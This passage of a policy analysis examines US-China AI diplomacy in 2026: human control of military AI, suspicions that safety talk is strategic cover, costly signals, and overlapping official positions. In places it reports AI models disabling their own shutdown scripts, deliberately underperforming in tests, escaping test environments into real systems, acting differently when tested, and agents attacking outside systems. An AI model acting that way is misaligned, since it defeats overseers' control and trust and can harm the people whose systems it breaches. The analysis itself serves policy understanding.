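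These statements differ in scope. Both navies have ship guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. If humans must be involved in any military decision, such a gun complies only if switching it on counts as involvement, and a single approval can then cover hundreds of shots. If the rule applies only to launching major operations, it does not affect the gun. Bessent's later wording is the more believable account of what two presidents with such weapons would accept. It is also much weaker, because he did not define "major" and a human can be "involved" without being able to refuse.

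The Chinese account is broader and does not present human control of AI as something the two sides agreed on. In Xinhua's readout, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". His statement covers all AI, including a runaway civilian model, and does not mention weapons or military operations. Xinhua reported it as something Xi called for, although it wrote elsewhere in the same readout that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for stable relations.

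The White House does not appear to have published its own text on the understanding. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

China's defence ministry did not confirm Bessent's account when it took questions on 26 November. A reporter mentioned the Shenzhen meeting and asked whether China would welcome a visit by the US defence secretary. The spokesman, Chen Xi, answered that China would work with the United States to carry out the presidents' "important consensus", but did not mention AI, according to the transcript on the Chinese military's news site (中国军网, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录*, 2026). Chen also confirmed that officers from the two countries had met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, overlapping with the summit. He said they discussed safety at sea and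 in the air. These officers would have to apply any rule on military AI, but they apparently did not discuss one.

Trump and Xi probably discussed human control of military AI. Bessent's account was specific, and Beijing had little reason to object because Jiang had taken a similar line in public two months earlier. There is much less evidence that Xi accepted the particular wording about major military actions. Both governments published the shared sentence after Lima, but after Shenzhen only Bessent described one, and as treasury secretary he has no military authority.

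Bessent argued that the rivalry over AI would not affect the understanding, because a requirement for human involvement has "nothing to do with competition". His argument is plausible for an invasion or a large air campaign, which takes so long to prepare that waiting for a human decision creates almost no disadvantage. It is less plausible for air defence or cyber operations, where a military that waits for a person may lose to one that does not.

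### Three hard cases

The table shows how each government's standards apply to an AI system that advises on early warning, a drone swarm that a commander approves once, and an automated cyber operation. The swarm has two entries because the result depends on whether anyone can recall it.

| Case | American policy | China's UN position | Bessent's wording on major operations | Xi's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
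| AI advises on early warning | Requires a human in the loop | Does not cover it | Satisfied if a person orders the launch | Satisfied if people can overrule the system |
| Swarm, with a working recall command | Allowed after review | Acceptable if it obeys the laws of war | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Swarm, after jamming cuts the link | Can be allowed within set limits | Neither acceptable nor unacceptable | Satisfied | Probably violated |
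| Automated cyber operation | Weapons directive excludes it | Not an unacceptable weapon | Depends on "major" | Requires human control |

Early warning is the case closest to the Lima commitment to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data and wrongly indicates, with high confidence, that missiles are on their way. A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, so a president has only minutes to decide. If the president orders a launch because of the false warning, a human has still made the decision, and both governments have kept the commitment.

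In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. His doubt was crucial, but the Lima statement does not require anyone to be in a position to question a warning. The American promise to keep a human in the loop for "informing" the president comes closer, although an officer who simply passes on the computer's conclusion might satisfy it. China has no equally detailed public commitment, and its UN criteria do not cover warning systems, because they carry no explosive and are not weapons.

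A drone swarm illustrates the difference between judgment and control. A commander might send 200 armed drones to destroy air defences within a marked area for one hour, with the drones choosing the individual targets. Both governments would allow this if the commander could recall the drones. American officials would cite the commander's decision and the limits on area and time, while Chinese officials would cite the recall command.

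If the enemy jams the radio link ten minutes after launch, the attack can continue under the American directive, because the commander made the judgment beforehand and the drones are still within their limits. Under China's paper, the swarm is no longer "acceptable" because nobody can suspend it, but it is not "unacceptable" either, because it still distinguishes between targets and does not learn. The paper leaves a large gap between the two categories, which includes swarms under jamming, a condition any army should expect in a war.

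A system may also satisfy part of the Chinese test but have difficulty meeting the American standard. If one tired operator is monitoring 200 drones and has a stop button, the operator can suspend the swarm at any time, which satisfies this part of the Chinese test. But if the drones attack faster than anyone can follow, it would be harder to show that the operator is exercising appropriate judgment over the use of force, as the American directive requires.

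In the cyber case, a military tells an AI agent to disable an air-defence network. The agent finds a flaw, moves through the network and shuts it down without asking anyone again. The American directive expressly excludes cyber capabilities, and the agent is not an unacceptable weapon under the Chinese criteria because it has no lethal payload. This is awkward for Beijing, which objected in March to reports that the Pentagon wanted AI to probe China's power grid but has proposed a ban that would not cover that AI.

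Xi's wording in Shenzhen would cover this case, since he referred to AI in general. Bessent's would cover it only if shutting down the network counts as a major military operation, and even then a human has already been involved, because an officer gave the agent its task. If the agent then spread to a hospital's computers and the agent's operators could not stop it, both governments would call that a loss of control. If the operators could have stopped it but were not watching, an American official could still argue that a human had launched the operation, and a Chinese official could argue that the agent had remained under human control.

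## Whether safety language is strategic cover

American and Chinese officials can describe an AI risk in the same words and still doubt each other's sincerity. These doubts became public in September 2026. On September 12, less than two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the leading laboratories to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed, but both governments rejected the idea. Trump said limits on AI would help China, and Chinese commentators said they would help the United States.

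### The Chinese suspicion

Many Chinese analysts believe that Americans use safety to justify restrictions on China and to freeze the American lead. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. American companies have the strongest models, and the US government wants to keep it that way.
2. Safety tests, audits and speed limits are harder on companies that are catching up than on those already ahead.
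3. The Americans who ask for such limits also want to keep advanced chips from China.
4. Meanwhile, they go on expanding their own laboratories.
5. Safety is therefore a pretext, and the real purpose is to hold China back.

In *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, several analysts made parts of the case that safety language is strategic cover. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the American companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies can absorb the cost of audits while smaller ones struggle. Earlier that month, China's commerce ministry had similarly warned Washington not to use distillation as a "pretext" for suppressing Chinese companies, Xinhua reported.

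The third premise is true of Amodei. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), he wrote that the United States should keep its chip controls and slow China's progress, but also said that a global slowdown would require Chinese cooperation. Whether the second premise is true depends on the rules of the slowdown. If only the leading companies slow down, the companies behind them catch up. A slowdown preserves the American lead only if China also slows down or cannot get the chips to use the extra time, and Amodei wanted both. His plan would therefore have had the effect Chinese analysts feared, whatever his reasons for proposing it.

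The argument fits the US government less well, because Trump refused the slowdown. Two days after the essay, he called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Boak's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). Chinese experts quoted in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) replied that both American camps want to contain China. But if calling for a slowdown and refusing one both count as proof of that aim, no American policy could count as evidence against it.

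Chinese officials may also see less distance between American companies and the American state than Americans do. According to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, by treating a private company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Some of the distrust is much older than AI. The unsigned article *MAD problem* cites Tong Zhao, an arms-control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, who says that China's 19th-century "unequal treaties" have made officials wary of deals that could lock the country into second place. The article also reports that some people in China fear Americans want to use exchanges of safety data to steal technical secrets.

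According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, other Chinese observers think Washington asks for negotiated limits when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. The timing in 2026 fits this view. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind on benchmark scores, compared with 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). But Anthropic released Mythos and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same year, and these events explain the American interest in talks at least as well.

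Influential people in China also think the shared risks are real. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that there was a "growing need" for cooperation on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026), published in the Beijing research group Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, collected other views around the May summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University worried that one country could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but warned against making AI security an "all-purpose justification" for restrictions on civilian AI, research and the movement of skilled people.

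### The American suspicion

American sceptics argue that China, because it is behind in AI, would have reasons to talk about safety even if it did not care about the subject. It would gain if the United States slowed down, if talks gave it technology or inside knowledge, or if other countries came to see it as the responsible power. It has also used other dialogues as leverage, for instance by suspending climate talks in 2022 over Taiwan. Sceptics conclude that nobody can infer much about Chinese intentions from what Chinese officials say about safety.

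The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* describes Beijing as unlikely to make or keep strong safety commitments, and as wanting talks to gain access to technology that China needs to catch up. The 2024 Geneva round gives this view some support. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls.

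But accounts of who wanted the talks differ. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, China had long sought an AI dialogue. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker who worked on the issue under Biden remembers pushing hard for one and initially getting "essentially a cold shoulder", partly because Beijing was unhappy about export controls. If Chinese officials had seen the talks mainly as a way to get American technology, they would probably have needed less persuading.

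The idea that China uses safety language to slow American laboratories has less support, though it is popular in Washington, where House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. In September, the heads of three leading American laboratories were asking for a slowdown. Beijing could have supported them, but its foreign ministry accused them of "fearmongering". *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that Trump wrote before the summit that China, like him, wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Beijing might still welcome limits that applied only to Americans, but nobody was offering such limits.

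A wish to look responsible is easier to document, and a government can have it while also wanting to reduce the risk. The speaker in ChinaTalk thought Beijing changed its mind about talks when it realised that the world expected the two strongest AI powers to lead, and that talking had little downside. ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) reported that China's ambassador Xie Feng later told *Newsweek* that the two countries should install "guardrails and brakes" together, and warned Washington against drawing an "iron curtain" around AI.

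Jeannette Chu, an American former export-control official, gave the clearest public statement of the intelligence-gathering motive when she spoke of learning about Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

Some American specialists reject the suspicion or think it matters little. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thinks Trump and Xi do not need a formal agreement and could simply acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects evidence of Chinese concern, including a UN Security Council briefing in which Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist who is not a policymaker, warned that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI work, has a reason to look for such evidence.

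### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement, true or false, that the speaker can make without giving anything up or risking a penalty. CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it fails to keep its word. The term is also used for acts that require an immediate sacrifice. A signal is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere government would find it harder to send than a sincere one would.

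A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing sincerely wants to reduce AI risks. The official then sees a signal and updates this belief with Bayes' rule:

belief afterwards = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × i)

Here p is the starting belief, s is how often sincere governments send the signal, and i is how often insincere ones do.

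| What the official sees | Sincere governments | Insincere governments | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement about safety | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| No statement | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| A costly act | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| No costly act | 40% | 90% | 31% |

The probability that a government is sincere is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%, if it makes the statement, and 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%, if it takes the costly act. Sincere governments make the statement more often than they take the costly act, but the statement is weaker evidence because insincere governments make it almost as often as sincere ones do.

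The second row suggests why governments bother with statements that hardly anyone believes. Making one raises trust by only three points, but staying silent lowers it by 17. Repeating a statement adds little, because a government gives up nothing by repeating it. An official whose trust starts at 10% would reach only 40% after seeing the costly act, so reasonable people who start with different levels of trust can still disagree after seeing the same event.

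Safety measures can burden governments and developers at different times. In examples from CSET, a government damages its reputation if it breaks a public commitment, and it pays for test facilities at the start. Monitoring the chips in data centres costs money for as long as it continues. Investing in AI models that people can interpret is expensive at first, but the developer may recover some of the cost later.

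Patell and Guest explain why even signals that require a large sacrifice may fail with advanced AI. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty is a shift in power, because an aggressive government will accept the sacrifice now and wait if the eventual gain is large enough. If insincere governments made the sacrifice 50% of the time instead of 10%, seeing it would raise an official's confidence that a government is sincere only to about 55%.

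The other difficulty is that governments change. Chinese officials who decided in 2024 that Biden was sincere about AI safety would have learned little about Trump, who revoked Biden's main order on the subject when he returned to office. American officials have dealt with Xi throughout, but his priorities can change as well.

### How seriously China takes AI safety

The best evidence of Chinese concern comes from measures that Beijing directs at its own people. In March 2026 the national cybersecurity emergency team warned users that attackers could hijack OpenClaw, an AI agent, and make it leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security issued its own guidance, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", whose title drew more than a million views on a Chinese social network, according to AI Safety in China. These warnings did not slow American laboratories or impress foreign diplomats. Neither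 did a rule described in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, which presumably drives some users away from Chinese companies.

Chinese regulators also turn guidance into standards quickly. Four months after releasing the first version of its risk framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards it needed. Some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 asked organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to convert such guidance into binding requirements much faster than the United States does. They also think Beijing still gives more weight to development than to risk, in both rhetoric and practice.

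Many of these measures address dangers other than those that most worry American negotiators. Lee argues that the main debate in China sets the Party's control over information and society against rapid adoption of AI. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security and the danger that a fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. He did not propose slowing development, and the government wants adoption of AI agents and similar products to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

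A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) described safety as rising among Beijing's priorities while remaining tied to geopolitical competition, and official attention has grown since then. AI Safety in China (2026) noted that China's AI regulator flagged both loss of control and biological risks in September 2026. But Lee thinks the scientists who work on these dangers have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries, and finds little sign in public military doctrine that the armed forces want restraint.

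China does have testing bodies. One is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined as the country's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. The state-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invites companies to register for safety evaluations, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The think tank that played down loss of control also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Publishing such an unflattering result suggests real technical interest. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless considered China's testing for frontier risks behind America's in late 2025.

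Safety practices vary among Chinese companies. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the international safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024. Others later joined a domestic pledge, and Singer (2025) found in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that their promises were similar to those of Western companies. Such promises are little evidence of real concern about safety unless outsiders can check whether they are kept. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results, which may or may not be evidence of caution.

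The word "safety" in a department's name can also mislead. ByteDance has reportedly created a top-level department for "AI data and safety", but most of the work listed in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) is preparing training data and checking its quality. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that the Party's political goals limit what any Chinese company or scientist can do.

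Moonshot's decision to limit the hacking ability of its newest Kimi model is a better signal of sincerity, because the company gave up performance that customers might have paid for. It removed cyberattack material from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's October 2026 report *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The new model is still far better at hacking than the previous one, which scored 33%.

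### What the United States has accepted at home

Some Chinese experts ask why Washington does not regulate its own laboratories first if it is so worried about frontier AI. Washington took some steps in that direction in 2026. After Anthropic announced Mythos, Trump signed an executive order that set up 30 days of voluntary government oversight before developers deploy a model, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

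These measures count against the Chinese suspicion that American safety language is strategic cover, because they apply to American companies and do nothing directly to hold China back. But they are voluntary, which makes them weaker evidence than a law would be. A company loses little by agreeing to an audit it expects to pass easily. The audits will be stronger evidence if a company has to delay a product because of what the auditors report.

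The administration's temporary restriction on Anthropic's newest system in June cost an American company more. But it limited foreigners' access, so a Chinese sceptic could call it another case of keeping technology from other countries.

Spending is similarly mixed evidence. For 2024, Congress provided up to $10 million to set up the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI. Anthropic recently agreed to spend $45 billion on computing from a single supplier, according to Global Times. The comparison is partly unfair because testing a model costs far less than building one, and companies also pay for safety work themselves. Still, an observer in Beijing who judged American priorities by spending would conclude that speed comes first.

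American laboratories have begun to accept some delay. Global Times complained in September that Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down while the company itself kept expanding. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Rivals can use that time, and Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, thinks American companies face the strongest pressure from one another, not from China. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay is still some evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic accepted the disadvantage without waiting for anyone else to agree.

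### Mixed motives, and negotiating without trust

Most people in this dispute have several motives at once, though the calculation above sorts governments into sincere and insincere. Amodei fears runaway AI and also wants democracies to stay ahead of China. The Council on Foreign Relations article accuses Beijing of using safety talks to get technology, but accepts that both countries want to keep certain dangerous models from being released. Chinese leaders worry about AI escaping human control partly because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, it would escape the Party's control too, and this self-interest makes their concern more believable.

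Each government also contains institutions with different priorities. China's security ministry and internet regulator care most about control, while its planning and industry ministries are responsible for spreading AI through the economy. In Washington, the Treasury leads the talks on shared risks and also helped write the November chip rule. The question of whether Beijing is sincere therefore has no single answer, and an American negotiator would learn more by asking which risks China would reduce even if doing so neither helped nor hurt the United States. China would almost certainly still try to prevent terrorist use of AI within its borders, but it probably wouldn't slow frontier AI development.

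Negotiators can also choose exchanges that are worth making even if the other side is acting in bad faith. Suppose American engineers explain how to build a test environment that an AI agent cannot escape. Even if their Chinese counterparts only wanted to copy American methods, fewer agents would escape. The Americans should not share a list of unfixed software flaws, because a dishonest partner could use it to attack. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie has suggested exchanges of the first kind, including work on models that behave differently when they detect a test, without asking either country to accept binding limits.

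Other specialists also favor small first steps. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes "selective sharing", in which the two sides start by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practice that leaves out export controls and access to American models. It also recommends that each delegation include senior officials and technical experts, which would avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thinks arms control is the wrong model for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need.

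Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes a more ambitious proposal for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The pact would not require trust, but each government would need some way to check that the other was also holding back, and neither has agreed to let the other inspect its laboratories.

The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends combining safety-only talks with "maximum pressure", including tighter export controls. This might give Beijing a stronger reason to bargain, but it would also support what Chinese sceptics already suspect. Offering chips in exchange for safety promises would instead make those promises even weaker evidence of sincerity than they are now, because an insincere government would also make them to get the chips.

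A negotiator can learn more from requests that are easy for an honest partner to meet and awkward for a dishonest one, and the incident channel will provide some. If Beijing uses it to report that a Chinese company's agents have escaped, before any journalist finds out, it will have accepted an embarrassment it could have avoided. American officials could learn more from one such report than from years of statements about human control, and Chinese officials could judge Washington in the same way.

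## Where official positions overlap

The two governments doubt each other's sincerity but have published many similar statements about AI. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for such statements in 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and corporate documents, which they read in the original languages.

### What the documents have in common

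The researchers collected the documents in April 2024 from a database of digital regulation and a report by Concordia AI, and added white papers and technical papers from leading AI companies. Most of the documents dated from 2023 or later. The researchers left out local rules, think-tank reports and international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own people. Agreement in such texts is better evidence of shared views than agreement in a summit communiqué, which officials write partly to please a foreign audience.

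The researchers went through each document line by line and labelled every relevant passage with the risk or governance method it discussed, using a list adapted from CSET. This produced 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two of them then independently graded the overlap in each category. "Strong" meant that nearly all the passages agreed, "moderate" that they agreed in part but with clear differences, and "weak" that most of them differed.

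| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; unexplainable decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks on AI content; model evaluations; testing by simulated attack |
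| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs such as computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The two governments agree most on subjects that hardly anyone disputes, such as the need for reliable systems. Runaway agents and attacks by non-state actors, which Bessent listed after the New York talks, mostly fall under dangerous capabilities, where the overlap was only moderate.

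The two countries' official concerns about chemical weapons overlap only partly. Biden's 2023 order focused on how much an AI model adds to what a would-be attacker could already do with the internet. A Chinese state-linked institute also tested models on hazardous chemicals, but it treated them as forbidden content, in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. A model would fail the Chinese test for repeating a recipe from an old textbook, even though this might add nothing to an attacker's abilities. It might still pass if it corrected an attacker's mistakes without using any forbidden words.

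Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Policies change quickly, published documents may not show how officials apply them, and a subject on which the two countries agree is not necessarily the most useful one to discuss. They also relied heavily on Biden's order, which Trump revoked after they had finished the analysis. They did not calculate how consistently different people applied the labels, so it is hard to tell how much the results depend on the researchers' judgment.

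About 85% of the American passages come from the executive branch, while almost half of the Chinese ones come from companies. Some of the overlap is therefore between the Biden administration and companies such as Alibaba or Tencent, and does not show that the Chinese government shared the administration's views.

Later work updates parts of this comparison. In 2024, Chinese companies knew about American tests for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an observation that Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations have since moved closer to American ones. The Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) helped write *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which covers models with public weights.

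The official documents have also changed since the researchers finished their comparison. Three months later, TC260 published its first list of AI risks, which includes weapons and loss of control. A new comparison would probably find more overlap on dangerous capabilities and less on bias, since the Trump administration wants to remove references to diversity policies from federal guidance.

### Texts that both governments have backed

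The Bletchley Declaration was the first international text on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. Twenty-eight countries and the EU adopted it in Britain on 1 November 2023, two weeks before Biden and Xi met at Woodside. It refers to substantial risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). Misuse and problems of control are two of the main dangers that the governments discuss today.

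In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the signatories also gave developers of the most powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. But they only encouraged developers to be open about their plans, and set no standard for the tests. On the summit's second day, the United States and a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies on a role for governments in testing models.

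In 2024 each government co-sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution led by the other. The American resolution, adopted on 21 March, was about safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. The Chinese resolution, adopted on 1 July, called for international cooperation to help developing countries build AI capacity, and the United States was one of more than 140 co-sponsors. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, and neither is binding or covers military AI.

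The resolutions show that Washington could accept an agenda based on development and that Beijing could accept one based on safety. They also show that accepting such an agenda can require little change in policy. The Chinese resolution called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, which a Chinese diplomat could easily read as a criticism of chip controls. Washington supported the text but tightened its controls again that December.

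The two governments' record at the AI summits is less consistent.

| Summit | Main text | Backers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement on safety, innovation and inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries | Did not sign | Signed |
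| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 86 countries and two international organisations | Endorsed | Endorsed |

China did not join the Seoul statement, although the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the company commitments there. In Paris, the new Trump administration refused to join the summit statement. Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

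The two governments again endorsed the same text in New Delhi, but it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). A draft of 10 February, which the Council of the EU circulated as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), opens with the idea that humanity should share AI's benefits, a theme Beijing has promoted for years. The United States endorsed the declaration in the same week that Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi. China endorsed it after being what TIME called "all but absent" from the summit. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of what either government would do.

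### What the two sides said in autumn 2026

Xi's remarks at the White House on 24 September 2026 were close to the language of the Bletchley Declaration. He called for the United States and China to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI and to keep it under human control. According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, which did not say whose account it was using, Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more.

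Among American statements, Bessent's come closest to the Chinese position. Before the New York talks, he told Curi and Caputo that he expected to discuss both open- and closed-weight models. Two days earlier, TC260 had warned in version 3.0 of its framework that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that outsiders have difficulty auditing a closed one. In his November speech, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

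Trump's own position is harder to match with Xi's. The week before the visit, he called fears that AI could cause human extinction a "hoax", according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). After the visit, Trump said he still intended to outpace China, Lee noted. The researcher Gabriel Wagner told The Guardian that there was "more common ground than people might assume" between the Chinese government and Anthropic's Amodei. Although Beijing accuses Anthropic of fearmongering, its published position on the most extreme risks is closer to the company's than to Trump's.

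The White House also announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the name "super intelligence", Sputnik reported. The next day, the Chinese government's English account of the same agreements still used "AI" throughout the passage that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes.

### Three grades of overlap

Official positions can overlap in wording, concerns, or proposed actions. Two governments share only wording if they use the same term but would disagree about which events it describes. They share a concern if both would regard the same event as harmful, even if they would respond differently. They share a proposed action if both have publicly supported the same step.

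| Subject | American source | Chinese source | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | CAISI's tests of Kimi K3 | TC260, version 3.0 | Same concern |
| Biological weapons | America's AI Action Plan | Version 3.0, according to Lee | Same concern |
| Loss of control | Bessent's list after the New York talks | TC260, version 3.0 | Same concern about escaped agents; same word for larger dangers |
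| Model testing | Bessent's November speech, according to EconoTimes | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Same proposed action in general terms, with partly different concerns |
| Incident warning | White House fact sheet, September 2026 | Chinese government statement, September 2026 | Same proposed action |

On cyberattacks, both governments worry that AI lets unskilled people carry out sophisticated operations. TC260 added in version 3.0 that agents pursuing a legitimate task may start attacks nobody asked for. Each government also worries about the other country's models. CAISI has tested how well Chinese models can hack. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).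 Neither government has proposed the obvious joint step of having each country limit its own models' hacking abilities.

There is less evidence of official Chinese concern about biological weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues found that TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft safety standard but removed the reference from a later draft. TC260 did include such weapons in its risk framework in September 2024. According to AI Safety in China, China's more recent white paper on arms control warned about AI and chemicals with both civilian and military uses but did not discuss AI's role in biological weapons.

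The two governments may be closer on using AI against biological weapons. Trump told the UN in September 2025 that he wanted an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. China has long wanted verification under that treaty, but through a binding agreement among all its members, which Washington rejected in 2001.

Both governments are concerned about AI agents that escape human control, but their shared use of the phrase "human control" is weak evidence that they agree on other loss-of-control risks. In version 3.0, TC260 described reports of models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, deliberately did badly in tests, or broke out of a test environment and entered real systems. Bessent wants to discuss the last kind of event. TC260 also called for work on internationally agreed guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. The Trump administration has made no similar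 proposal, and the president dismisses the most extreme of these risks.

The United States and China both want AI models tested before release and want to exchange testing methods, though for different reasons. They also have similar ideas about who should do the testing. In an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, Li Yangchun, of a Chinese government-linked research institute, described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. American companies have voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors.

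Siddiqui and colleagues observed that Chinese tests in 2024 focused more on politically sensitive content than on dangers to national security. A model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen but helps someone write malicious software could pass the Chinese tests and fail the American ones. Engineers from the two countries could still compare how they keep a model from detecting that it is being tested, because that problem is the same whatever the test is for.

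Of the five subjects, only incident warning has a joint commitment that both governments have announced in nearly the same words. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese government used the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI". By mid-November, neither had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

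### Whether vague agreement is worth having

Sceptics object that shared wording can hide a disagreement and make officials think they have settled it. Lee responds to Xi's call for human control by asking, "whose control?" An American engineer would probably think of an operator who can switch a system off, while for the Communist Party, control also includes authority over what the system tells people. The word "misuse" is also ambiguous. Chen's essay begins with hostile forces using AI to influence public opinion, and some of those he has in mind could be critics whom Washington would defend. Both governments can comply with a joint sentence without changing anything if each reads it in its own way.

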